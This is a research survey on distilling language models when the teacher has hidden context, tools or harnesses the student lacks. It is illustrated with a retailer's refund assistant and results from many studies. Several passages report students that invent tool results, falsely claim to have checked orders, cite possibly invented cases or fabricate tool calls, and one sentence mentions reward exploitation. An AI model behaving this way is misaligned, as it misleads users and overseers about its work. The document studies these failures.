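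Hidden text also changes how a teacher writes, apart from any facts it reveals. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that a worked solution can affect a teacher's notation, style and tendency to stop, even if the solution is for a different problem. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) replaced each hidden solution with one from another problem. The teacher's token probabilities shifted in nearly the same direction as with the problem's own solution, away from exploration and reflection in both cases.

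These findings are compatible with Hossain and colleagues' results. In their test, an unrelated solution did not help the model recover from failed attempts, and at 1.7 billion parameters it succeeded only 32% of the time. The right solution helps a teacher find the answer, but any solution may be enough to change the teacher's style. So removing specific facts from a teacher's prompt might not restore the expressions of doubt that a student needs.

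### Choosing what to hide

The simplest remedy is to keep the text in the student's prompt during both training and use. If c_S and c_T are the same, there is no hidden text and no imitation gap. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Orca 2* that small models are best used this way, to reason over knowledge supplied in the prompt, because fine-tuning does little to expand what they know.

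Giving the student the same text makes its prompt longer and more expensive to run, and some of the text is not available when the student is in use. Gao adds that people rely on so much unstated information that a developer will probably miss some of it. For the retailer, a sensible compromise is to leave the long policy out of the student's prompt, since it is the same every time, and keep the short order record. If the policy changes, the retailer has to retrain the student or put the new policy in its prompt.

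Mitra and colleagues hid from the student only the instructions about how to approach a task, a technique they call prompt erasing. They sorted their tasks into 126 groups, chose a strategy for each, and wrote detailed instructions for the teacher. Before training, they replaced these instructions with one general prompt that describes a cautious assistant, so the student had to infer the strategy from the task.

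One task was to put the five sentences of a story in order. In an example from Mitra and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the wrong order when it had no special instructions, when asked to think step by step, and when asked to explain its answer. It succeeded only when told to follow a five-step method that included finding the theme and looking for causes and effects. A student can learn this method without seeing the instructions, because it can tell from the task when to use it. The researchers created 5,000 such examples and compared Orca 2 with other models on new stories. They did not compare it with a student trained with the detailed instructions, so this test does not show how much erasing the instructions contributed.

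*Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden instructions with hidden answers. Students learned to translate logic puzzles into formulas that a computer program could solve. Each trained on-policy with a larger teacher, which saw either the correct formulas for each puzzle or only a short formatting rule, such as which symbol to use for "either A or B, but not both". In seven of eight tests on a dataset not used in training, students whose teacher saw the formatting rule scored 4 to 17 points higher than those whose teacher saw the correct formulas.

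Hidden answers did help on the original datasets. In an off-policy test with a four-billion-parameter teacher, they raised a strict measure of consistent accuracy from 28.0 to 42.7 on one dataset. The formulas follow from the puzzle's text, so the student could learn to derive them. The conditions also favored the instructions, because Yu and colleagues wrote the instructions after studying the student's errors, and all the datasets used the same formatting rules.

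### Filtering, asking and abstaining

When the student cannot infer the hidden facts, a developer can drop or replace the examples that depend on them. Lin and colleagues had a model identify the instructions that called for factual answers, then replaced the human-written responses to those instructions with ones the student had written before fine-tuning. Combined with preference training for accuracy, this raised FActScore by 5.6 points over their standard training without making the model less helpful. The replacement responses do not teach the student new facts, though, and a retailer that dropped every reply based on an order record would have few refund conversations left to train on.

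Hossain and colleagues instead trained only on attempts that reached the correct answer. Their students improved by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points on average at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 for ordinary on-policy self-distillation. Their method needed eight attempts per problem rather than one.

The gains are also hard to measure precisely. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that AIME has only 30 questions, so one changed answer moves a score by more than three points. They add that random sampling alone can change a single run's score by up to 15 points. Hossain and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging 12 answers per question over three competitions, but most of their results come from a single training run.

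Filtering out failed attempts also discards the problems where a student has the most to learn. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selected mathematics problems that a student had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on text from a teacher that had guidance the student could not see improved the student substantially, both on these problems and on similar new ones. On-policy training barely helped, because the student never wrote the beginning of a successful solution for the teacher to build on. Teacher-written text can therefore be worth keeping when the student could learn to produce it, even if it cannot yet.

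When a student cannot infer a fact, the best response may be to ask for it or to say that the information is missing. The teacher has to demonstrate this without the hidden text. Instructing the teacher to ask when the date is uncertain changes nothing if its prompt includes the order record, because the record gives the date. If the developer removes the record and the teacher asks for the order number, its reply is the same for all four delivery dates. The mutual information is then zero, and the student can match the teacher exactly.

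Too many such examples could teach the student to ask for things it already knows, such as the refund policy. Training on "I don't know" can also make a model answer fewer questions. Gekhman and colleagues' model left nearly half of the test questions unanswered after this training.

Reinforcement learning can also find the cautious behavior that an informed teacher never shows. Weihs and colleagues trained an extra copy of the student to predict the teacher's actions from the student's own observations. The student imitated the teacher where the copy succeeded and learned from reward elsewhere. This method outperformed imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two in a range of games and simulated navigation tasks. It requires a reward that measures success accurately, and Gao warns that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Even if the retailer's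 student learns to ask for the order number, it still needs a way to look up the order.

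## When the teacher has tools the student lacks

When the student lacks one of the teacher's tools, that tool's results are hidden text, which can leave an imitation gap. The student also cannot call the tool, so a developer who trains on the teacher's trajectories has to decide what to do with the steps that used it.

### Three ways to record a lookup

Suppose the retailer's teacher no longer has the delivery date in its prompt and has to look it up. Each customer gives an order number, but nobody could work out the date from the number alone. As before, a quarter of the kettles arrived on each of four dates. Let m be the customer's message, k the teacher's call to the lookup tool, r the result and a the reply.

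The retailer can keep the full record and give the student the tool. Training programs usually mask tool results, because the tool writes them, so the loss is:

L = −log q(k | m) − log q(a | m, k, r)

The student can learn both the call and the reply, because the call needs only the order number in the message and the reply needs only the date in the result. With a new customer, the student makes the call and gets that customer's date. It may still make mistakes, but not because it lacks information.

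If the retailer keeps the record but does not give the student the tool, the loss is exactly the same, and the student learns to make the call just as well. The problem appears in use, when the harness may reject the call with an error message. This never happens in the training file, where a date follows every call. The student has learned only to respond with a lookup, so it may repeat the call until it runs out of turns. If no program intercepts the call, the student goes on generating text and may write the result itself. Its reply would then treat the invented result as if it came from the tool. If the retailer had not masked the results, training would have taught the student to write them, with a probability of 0.25 for each date.

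The retailer can instead delete the tool call and its result and keep only the reply. The loss becomes −log q(a | m), and the student has to guess the date, as it did without the order record. It may also write that it has checked the order. If every reply in the training file begins "I've checked your order", the student learns to produce those words with near certainty, far more reliably than it learns the date.

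### Replacing calculations with reasoning

Deleting a tool call from the teacher's output does less harm when the tool's result follows from the student's input, as a calculator's does. But the result alone does not show the student how to derive it.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, replaced each tool call with worked steps. Their teacher, GPT-4o-mini, solved mathematics problems with tools for algebra and calculus. On 50 hard intermediate algebra problems, the tools raised its accuracy from 20% to 36%. Huang and colleagues kept only the trajectories that ended in the right answer. For each call, a second model received the tool's description and inputs and solved that problem in words. A third model compared this answer with the tool's output. If they disagreed, the second model tried again, up to three times.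 A final model merged the steps into one continuous solution.

Huang and colleagues produced 11,600 solutions this way and report that training on them made a small open model better at solving competition-level mathematics problems without tools. The method would not help the retailer, because a model cannot work out a delivery date from an order number by reasoning.

### A student that calls missing tools

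Ye, Lu and colleagues tested several kinds of training data on a student with fewer tools than its teacher in *Harness-Zero* (September 2026). In their chemistry task, the model sees a molecule and has to name the molecules that would produce it in a single reaction. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, had a minimal harness whose only tool runs Bash commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system).

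Ye and colleagues also built a specialized chemistry harness. Over three rounds, another model studied the student's failures and added components to prevent them. The harness had three extra tools. One proposed starting molecules from a library of known reactions, one checked each proposal for problems such as missing atoms, and one checked and reformatted the final answer. The harness also included written advice and automatic checks that could stop the model from finishing too early.

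The researchers collected one attempt at each of 500 training tasks from each source in the table below. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the teacher and the reviewer. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on each source's attempts, including the failed ones, and tested each copy on 100 other tasks, giving it only the Bash tool.

| Source of the training data | Source's success rate | Student's score |
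|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | 12% |
| Teacher, Bash only | 52.0% | 12% |
| Teacher with the extra tools | 62.0% | 3% |
| Untrained student with the extra tools | 39.4% | 12% |
| Student with a reviewer, no guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student with a reviewer that has the answer | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student with a reviewer that has guidance from the specialized harness | 59.4% | 30% |

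The extra tools improved the teacher, but training on its trajectories made the student worse. The trained student kept calling chemistry tools that it did not have, and many of its attempts reached the turn limit. The derivation for the retailer predicts the same failure when a record contains a lookup call that the student cannot make. However, training on trajectories that the untrained student had produced with the extra tools did no damage. Ye and colleagues blame the missing tools in both cases but do not explain why the teacher's trajectories were so much more harmful.

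Training on the teacher's attempts didn't help even when the student could run every command in them. With only Bash, the teacher solved 52% of the training tasks, but the student trained on those attempts scored 12%, the same as before training. Ye and colleagues suggest that the teacher's reasoning was beyond the student's ability, and that the teacher's attempts rarely showed how to recover from the mistakes a student makes. The teacher may also have relied on knowledge of chemistry that the student lacked.

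### A reviewer limited to the student's actions

The remedy in *Harness-Zero* uses the specialized harness only while collecting training data. The student works in its own minimal harness and proposes a response. Before anything runs, a reviewer reads the proposal and everything the student has seen. The reviewer also has a private guide that Ye and colleagues adapted from the specialized harness. It either passes the proposal or replaces it with a complete response that the student could have written, containing at most one Bash command. The student's harness then runs the accepted response and adds the result to the student's context. The training file excludes the guide and the reviewer's comments.

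In one of the same paper's spreadsheet tasks, for example, some workbooks contain cells that are already filled in as examples, and the student often overwrote them. The specialized harness compared the finished workbook with the original and prevented the model from stopping if any of these cells had changed. The reviewer cannot open the workbook, so when the student tries to finish without checking, the reviewer replaces that response with a command that writes and runs a short comparison script. The student sees the output on its next turn, so the training record contains both the check and its result. For the retailer, the equivalent would be to replace an unavailable lookup with a question to the customer about when the kettle arrived.

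In chemistry, the guide explained how to write scripts to replace the three tools. A reviewer with this guide raised the student's score to 30%. A reviewer given the right answer produced far more successful trajectories, but its student reached only 15%. Ye and colleagues think that having the answer led to shortcuts that the student could not repeat on new problems. Hidden instructions also mostly worked better than hidden answers in Yu and colleagues' logic puzzles.

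It is less clear how much the student's own proposals contributed. In chemistry, the teacher, as reviewer, replaced 88.4% of them and wrote 94.1% of the tokens in the training data. The main difference from the student that scored 12% was probably the guide's procedure. A comparison in which the teacher followed the guide by itself in the student's harness would have settled the question, but there was none.

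### Results in three domains

Ye and colleagues also trained students on spreadsheet tasks and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. In AppWorld, the reviewer replaced only 14.9% of the student's responses.

| Test | Student, Bash only | Student with the specialized harness | Distilled student, Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| AppWorld | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
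| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

On average, the distilled students did slightly better without the specialized harnesses than the untrained model did with them. They also needed less input, which in chemistry fell from an average of about 118,000 tokens per task to 15,000. A single student trained on all three datasets gained less, averaging 35.8%.

Removing the tools still lowered the chemistry score by eight points. Ye and colleagues explain that the spreadsheet and AppWorld harnesses mainly supplied procedures, such as inspecting a file before editing it. The chemistry harness also supplied a library of reactions and working code. In 60 test tasks, the untrained model checked its proposals with standard chemistry software only when it had the specialized harness. The trained student had learned to check them in all 60. In 88 tasks, the untrained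 model listed several candidate reactions only with the harness. The student listed several in only 59 of these, because proposing good candidates requires knowledge of the reactions, whereas checking is a short routine.

The reviewer's guide accounts for only part of the AppWorld gain. Training the student on its own successful attempts, with twice as many attempts to choose from, raised its score to 50.0% and gave almost three-quarters of the full improvement. The same method did not improve the spreadsheet score and raised the chemistry score by two points. Training on the teacher's Bash trajectories raised the AppWorld score to 32.1% but lowered the spreadsheet score to 20.0%.

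The chemistry test had 100 tasks with one attempt at each, so the standard error is about three points for a score of 12% and nearly five for a score of 30%. The rise to 30% and the fall to 3% are probably real. The differences between 11%, 12% and 15% could easily be due to chance, and so could the eight points lost by removing the chemistry tools. Each chemistry student also came from a single training run. When Ye and colleagues repeated the spreadsheet training with two other random seeds, the scores were 43% and 49%, so the seed alone can change a result by several points.

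All the distilled students were copies of one nine-billion-parameter model. A more capable student might notice that a tool is missing and stop calling it. The method also needs a strong reviewer. In a test without training, a larger Qwen model scored 36% when it reviewed its own chemistry work with the guide, compared with 48% when it used the specialized harness directly.

### Distilling multi-step workflows

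Some harnesses improve a model mainly by calling it several times, for instance once to write a plan and again to carry it out. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) trained a model to do the work of such a workflow in a single response, a method they call on-policy harness self-distillation. As in other on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model with extra text in its prompt, here what the workflow has produced, such as the plan.

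One workflow predicts the criminal charge from a description of a case. It retrieves five similar cases with known charges and drafts a prediction. It then retrieves five cases with the predicted charge and five with other charges, and makes a final decision. On a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, Qwen3-8B scored 55.3 by itself and 60.2 with the workflow. After distillation, it scored 69.5 without the workflow, compared with 62.4 for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Adding the workflow back lowered the distilled model's score to 68.4.

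The gains in mathematics were smaller. The distilled model solved 69.5% of competition problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 66.6% after reinforcement learning. In both domains, Zhao and colleagues reported each method's best test score from any point in training, which probably overstates how well they all perform.

They argue that a student can learn a procedure, such as planning or checking, because it can carry out the same steps using only the question. It can learn to compare cases from a workflow that retrieves them, but not the contents of the cases the workflow would retrieve next. It cannot learn live access to anything, such as a web search for current events. Their practical test is to remove the extra information from the workflow and run it on the untrained model. If most of the benefit remains, distillation should work. The retailer's lookup would fail this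 test because it does nothing without the order data.

### Claims of tool use that never happened

A student can learn to write as if it had retrieved something. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate 40 responses that the distilled legal model wrote with no retrieved cases in its prompt. GPT-4o judged that 97.5% of them cited a specific past case as evidence. The figure was 90% for a second model, trained to classify chemical reactions. Models that started from the same weights but were trained with reinforcement learning or on reference answers did this in 2.5% to 7.5% of responses.

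Here distillation was very probably the cause, because the starting model and the task were the same and the rate was only 7.5% early in training. Zhao and colleagues see the citations as a sign that the student has learned to reason by comparing cases, and its accuracy did improve. But GPT-4o did not check whether the cited cases existed. Some may be cases the student remembers from training and others may be invented, and someone reading the response cannot tell which are which.

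The evidence on invented tool calls is more mixed. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that each required a particular tool, covering 296 tools in all, but did not provide the tool. A judge model counted how often the tested model made up a tool and its output instead of reporting that it had none.

| Model | Ordinary instruction-tuned version | Version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
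|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% |

These released models differ in more than distillation, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The test requests also named the missing tool as though it were available, which encouraged the models to make things up.

Yin and colleagues found a similar increase without distillation. When they used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model to reason before calling tools, its rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. With the same data and rewards but no reasoning step, it rose only to 41.4%. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools, also raised the rate. Training a model to reason at length therefore seems to be enough to cause the problem, and distillation is one way to train a model to reason at length.

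The derivation most directly predicts false claims of having checked when a student trains on replies from which a developer has deleted the tool calls. None of these experiments tested that case. The closest parallel is *FLAME*, where training on text written with retrieved documents made a student's biographies slightly less accurate.

In the reinforcement-learning experiment, telling the model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to teach it to use the tool when it was available and to admit when it was missing. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. A retailer that wants its student to admit when it cannot look something up may have to accept some loss of this kind.

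### Students that misuse the tools they have

Giving the student the teacher's tools lets it get the information it lacked, but does not ensure that it uses the tools well. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 235-billion-parameter teacher on mathematics problems with calculation tools. The small model called tools more often but got fewer answers right. Its rate of invalid calls, such as malformed ones, was 31.6%, against the teacher's 1.7%.

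The small model's accuracy was 73.2% when all its tool calls were valid and 43.4% when one was not, while the teacher's fell by only half a percentage point. Harder problems may cause both invalid calls and wrong answers, so the invalid calls may not account for the whole difference. Some valid calls also did harm. In one example, the small model correctly reached the answer 1, then checked it with two more calls that contained mistakes and changed its answer to 5.

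Choi and colleagues used the teacher's trajectories to set rewards for reinforcement learning instead of training on their text:

reward = 0.7 × correct answer + 0.3 × same tools as the teacher + 0.1 × all calls valid

Each term is 1 or 0. The student can use the tools in any order and any number of times, as long as it uses the same set as the teacher. The table gives average scores for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on the mathematics tests and on questions that require a search tool it had not used in training.

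| Training | Mathematics | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's trajectories | 22.5 | 14.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 26.1 | 18.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 28.6 | 20.7 |

Sequence-level distillation, or fine-tuning on the teacher's trajectories, barely helped, even though the student had the same tools. More than half of the gain over fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning without the teacher. The teacher's choice of tools and the reward for valid calls added about two points on each test.

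A teacher can also correct a tool call before it runs. If a developer edits the call afterwards, the record pairs the new call with the old call's result. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) had the student write a few tokens at a time. The teacher kept the tokens up to the first one that was not among its own most likely choices, replaced that token with its top choice, and let the student continue from there. A tool call ran only after the teacher had checked the whole turn. The student then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on the corrected trajectory.

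After a further round of reinforcement learning, this method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 2.5 points on questions that need a search engine and 2.8 points on questions about images, counting the best of four attempts. It beat reinforcement learning alone by about two points on each. These gains are uncertain because Park and colleagues trained each version only once.

The most informative test turned off only the teacher's corrections inside tool calls. These corrections made up only 0.82% of the tokens the student wrote for the image questions. Without them, the student's score on the highest-resolution images, before reinforcement learning, fell from 65.0 to 50.5, below the 58.0 of ordinary on-policy distillation. A wrong token in a call can send the tool to the wrong part of an image, and everything the student writes afterwards depends on the result. But because the teacher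 fixes these calls before they run, the student does not see the errors that bad calls cause until reinforcement learning begins.

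## When the student is moved to a different harness

The students in *Harness-Zero* failed partly because they called tools they did not have. A student can fail in much the same way even when its harness has an equivalent for every tool the teacher used, because the tool names, call formats, prompts, results or rules about turns may still differ from those in its training data.

### One lookup, two interfaces

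Suppose the retailer's teacher looked up orders by writing `lookup_order(order_number="48213")` and got back a line such as "Delivered March 25". The retailer trains the student on the full trajectories, then gives it a working lookup in newer software. There, the student has to write `orders(action="find", email="ana@example.com")`, and it gets back a list of all the customer's orders, with dates in the form 2026-03-25.

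The student can use the new tool if it uses the description in the prompt, but training did little to teach it to do so. Let h be the tool descriptions and, as before, m the customer's message and k the call. The loss on the call is −log q(k | m, h), and h is the same in every training example. A student that copies the tool's name from h therefore gets the same loss as one that has memorized `lookup_order`, and the two behave differently only when the harness changes.

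If half the examples came from each harness, and nothing else in the context identified the harness, the memorizing student would have to guess between two names. This would add at least one bit per call to its loss, so training would favor a student that uses h. But the student might only learn to tell these two harnesses apart, which would not help it in another one.

In the new harness, the memorizing student writes the tool's old name and the program rejects the call. A student that uses the new name may still pass an order number where the tool expects an email address. If the call is correct, the student still has to find the kettle in a list of orders, though every result in its training data described only one order.

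### Coding agents in four harnesses

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because developers often train them in one harness and users run them in another. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four fine-tuned models and their base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Most public training data for coding agents comes from the OpenHands harness. Claude Code and OpenCode are terminal programs with a separate planning stage, and mini-swe-agent is a program of about 100 lines in which the model can only type commands. The researchers' software translated messages between each harness and each model, so they did not have to modify the harnesses.

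| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 50.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |

SWE-Lego solved 52.6% of the issues in OpenHands but 8.4% in OpenCode. It wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not parse, and most of its runs there contained no usable action. Its score in OpenCode is therefore a poor measure of how well it can fix code.

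SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code, whose fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens conflicted with the 32,768-token context they were trained with. The table gives their scores after the researchers extended the models' context.

### Does fine-tuning cause the gap?

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that it does. The gap between best and worst scores is 21.0 and 13.6 points for the two base models, and ranges from 27.8 to 44.2 points for the fine-tuned models.

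But a model with a low score has fewer points to lose. If a new harness cut every model's score by 40%, a score of 29.0 would fall by 11.6 points and a score of 52.6 by 21.0. It therefore helps to compare the share of its OpenHands score that each model keeps. In mini-swe-agent, SWE-Lego keeps 71% of its score and its base model keeps 28%. The table has 12 scores for fine-tuned models outside OpenHands. In six of them, the fine-tuned model keeps a larger share than its base model. Fine-tuning raised the score in 11 of the 12, all except SWE-Lego in OpenCode, though often by less than in OpenHands.

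The OpenHands column is also an imperfect reference because the fine-tuned models' scores there come from earlier reports, not the researchers' own runs, and two of the four models were not trained mainly in OpenHands.

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test. They had one teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, work on issues from the same collection in mini-swe-agent and in OpenHands. They then trained a separate copy of a Qwen3 model on 12,000 successful trajectories from each harness and tested both copies in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified.

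| Training harness | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

The students differed only in the harness that produced their training data, so the training must explain why each did so much better in its own harness. Before training, the model scored 22.0% in OpenHands. Training on 12,000 successful mini-swe-agent trajectories did not improve that score and may have lowered it, although a three-point difference on 500 issues could be chance.

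This supports a narrower version of the claim in *DCAS*. Fine-tuning on one harness teaches a student both to fix code and to operate that harness. In another harness, the student's trouble with the interface can hide most of what it learned about fixing code.

### Ceiling and mismatch

A student's score can drop after a move because the new harness suits the model less well, or because the student is unfamiliar with it. To separate these causes, let S be the student's score in the new harness. Let C be the score of a student with the same base model and comparable data that trained in that harness. C is the harness's ceiling for this model and training recipe, and the difference between C and S is the mismatch:

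S = C − mismatch

In Peng and colleagues' table, the OpenHands student fell by 25.5 points, from 53.5 to 28.0, when it moved to mini-swe-agent. The ceiling in mini-swe-agent is 57.9, which is higher than in OpenHands, so the mismatch is 57.9 minus 28.0, or 29.9 points, which is more than the whole drop. The mini-swe-agent student fell by 38.9 points when it moved to OpenHands. The lower ceiling there explains 4.4 of those points, and mismatch explains the other 34.5.

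The highest achievable solve rate depends on the model as well as the harness. Qwen3-32B solved only 8.0% of the issues in mini-swe-agent, but Thangarajah and colleagues note that a strong frontier model can solve more than 74% with it. Their table can't be used to separate the effects of model and harness, because it doesn't include matching students trained in each of the other harnesses.

A developer can reduce the mismatch by training the student in the new harness, but raising the ceiling requires a better harness, model or training recipe. A student can also improve when it moves, if the new harness has a high enough ceiling to outweigh the mismatch. Peng and colleagues trained a personal-assistant agent that solved 59.6% of its test tasks at least once in three attempts. When they ran the same model in a stronger harness, ZeroClaw, it solved 73.9%.

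### Changing only the tool definitions

Two harnesses usually differ in many ways at once. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed only the tool definitions, rewriting a simulated environment's tools in 31 ways while keeping the tasks and possible actions the same. Some versions renamed functions or merged all the functions in one domain into a single tool with an "operation" argument. Another version required the model to open a transaction, write each argument in a separate call and then commit the result.

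Adding prefixes to tool names, reordering arguments and removing descriptions made little difference to most models. Merging all the tools lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine open models, and the transaction version reduced success to near zero for many of the older ones. The newest open models handled the changes best. Success rates for two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, still varied by 32 points between equivalent versions.

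Many of the failed calls described the right action in the wrong form. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% with the original tools to 36% with the merged ones. When Liu and colleagues had the environment carry out the action that each invalid call described, the rate rose by 38 points, recovering nearly all of the loss. They had not trained these models on the original tools, so a model can be sensitive to tool definitions even without fine-tuning on one harness.

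Narrow training can make the problem much worse. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. During training, an agent moved by writing `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. The researchers then tested the agents with renamed tools, so the same action became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. A harder test also grouped the 13 tools into five, so the call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

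A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent still worked when the tools were renamed, but grouping them lowered its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. With the grouped tools, 81.2% of its calls were invalid, and many used names that existed in neither version, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`. When trained with a different algorithm, the agent succeeded in 2.7% of the grouped-tool tasks, down from 13.5% before any training.

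These agents had a harness with one-line tool descriptions. Another agent trained and ran in a harness that explained when each tool could be used, listed the valid tools at every step and stated what the agent was carrying. With the grouped tools, 95.7% of its calls were valid and it lost only 17.3 points. An agent with the list of valid tools but short descriptions still made invalid calls 75.1% of the time, so the list alone was not enough. Fuller descriptions may have taught the agent to consult them, although they also gave it more help during the test.

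Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on simple map and calculation tasks. Both kinds of agent coped when the call format used "args" instead of "arguments", or when results arrived as plain text instead of structured data. The fine-tuned agent did worse when tools had random names such as "Tool_2A3D", or when a familiar tool's new description forbade its use. It also tended to ignore replies that directed it to a replacement tool, and to continue as if the original call had worked.

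Random names hurt this agent, but among Liu and colleagues' models they hurt only the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Memorization could explain the difference, since only the fine-tuned agent had learned the original names in training.

### Training on several harnesses

Peng and colleagues conclude that a student needs training on several harnesses to work well across them. Their full dataset has about 95,000 trajectories from mini-swe-agent and 12,000 from OpenHands. A student trained on it scored 64.3% in mini-swe-agent, 62.1% in OpenHands, and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which was absent from the training data. OpenSWE-32B, a model from another team, scored 62.4% in OpenHands, its own harness, but 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. The two models also differ in base model and training data, so the number of harnesses may explain only part of the gap.

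In a more informative comparison from *Orchard*, the student trained on 12,000 OpenHands trajectories alone scored 53.5% in OpenHands, and the one trained on the full dataset scored 8.6 points higher. The additional trajectories all came from mini-swe-agent, but a student trained only on mini-swe-agent trajectories had gained nothing in OpenHands. A modest number of examples from a harness may be enough for a student to use in that harness what it learned in others.

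The results for unfamiliar harnesses are less encouraging. Nex-N1's developers trained it on trajectories in several formats, and it did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but its score fell by about half in OpenCode and by more than two-thirds in mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as evidence that mixing harnesses is not enough. Le and colleagues (2026) also report that training on several harnesses did not improve transfer to a harness held out of training.

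Liu and colleagues ran training experiments that help explain the disagreement. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct sequences of tool calls for 2,000 requests. A script wrote these sequences instead of a teacher model, but the loss is the same as in sequence-level distillation. One set of students saw only the original tool definitions, and the other saw seven versions, including all four in this table of success rates.

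| Tool definitions in the test | Before training | Trained on the original only | Trained on seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| All tools merged | 36% | 47% | 70% |
| Transactions | 28% | 18% | 51% |
| Model must look up tool details first | 7% | 2% | 74% |

Training on several versions greatly improved performance on the difficult ones but lowered it on the original tools. The results varied widely between training runs. Reinforcement learning on the same mixture produced similar or larger gains without lowering performance on the original tools.

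In another experiment, the researchers tested a student on changes that its training had not included. Its score rose by 14.6 points on the changes it had trained on and by 8.8 points on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 points on new ways of splitting or merging tools.

Both sides of the disagreement can therefore be right. A developer who wants one student to work in several known harnesses should include all of them in the training data. The student's performance in an unknown harness may depend more on whether that harness resembles one in the training data than on how many harnesses the data included.

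Altering existing trajectories is an easier way to add variety. Lv and colleagues changed 30% of their training data by renaming tools, rewriting descriptions and inserting unexpected results followed by a suitable response. In their test with forbidden tools, the fine-tuned agent's accuracy had been 50.4 points lower than under normal conditions, and training on the altered data reduced this gap to 4.1 points. In the test with replacement tools, the gap fell from 45.3 points to 5.3. They generated the alterations without reference to the test cases, but the two were similar, so an entirely new harness would be a harder test.

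### Teaching the student to plan

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the gap to planning. Some harnesses have the model write a plan before it edits any code. Harnesses also encourage different habits, such as how long the model explores before editing and what it does after a failure. A student that learned to plan well by itself might depend less on its harness.

To test this, the researchers had a teacher, GLM-4.7, write a plan for each issue in Claude Code and then carry it out. They kept the 576 trajectories that solved the issue and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on them. They then tested the student with and without an instruction to write its own plan first.

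| Harness | Base, no plan | Student, no plan | Base, own plan | Student, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, training version | 42.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 42.4 |

The student also did well in a newer version of Claude Code, scoring 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one. The paper reports gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, but these compare a student that plans with a base model that doesn't. When both plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points, compared with 7.6 in Claude Code. The OpenCode gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

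Training in one harness did not measurably hurt the student's performance in the other two, but the student gained most in the harness it trained in. When neither run included a plan, the base model did better in OpenCode than in Claude Code, but after training it did better in Claude Code.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from planning. A student trained only on the teacher's planning phase scored 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan, slightly more than the student trained on both phases. Thangarajah and colleagues believe the planning-only student had absorbed good working habits. But the planning phase includes many turns of exploring the code with Claude Code's tools, so the student may simply have learned to use those tools. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of planning from the effects of tool definitions, turn handling and context limits.

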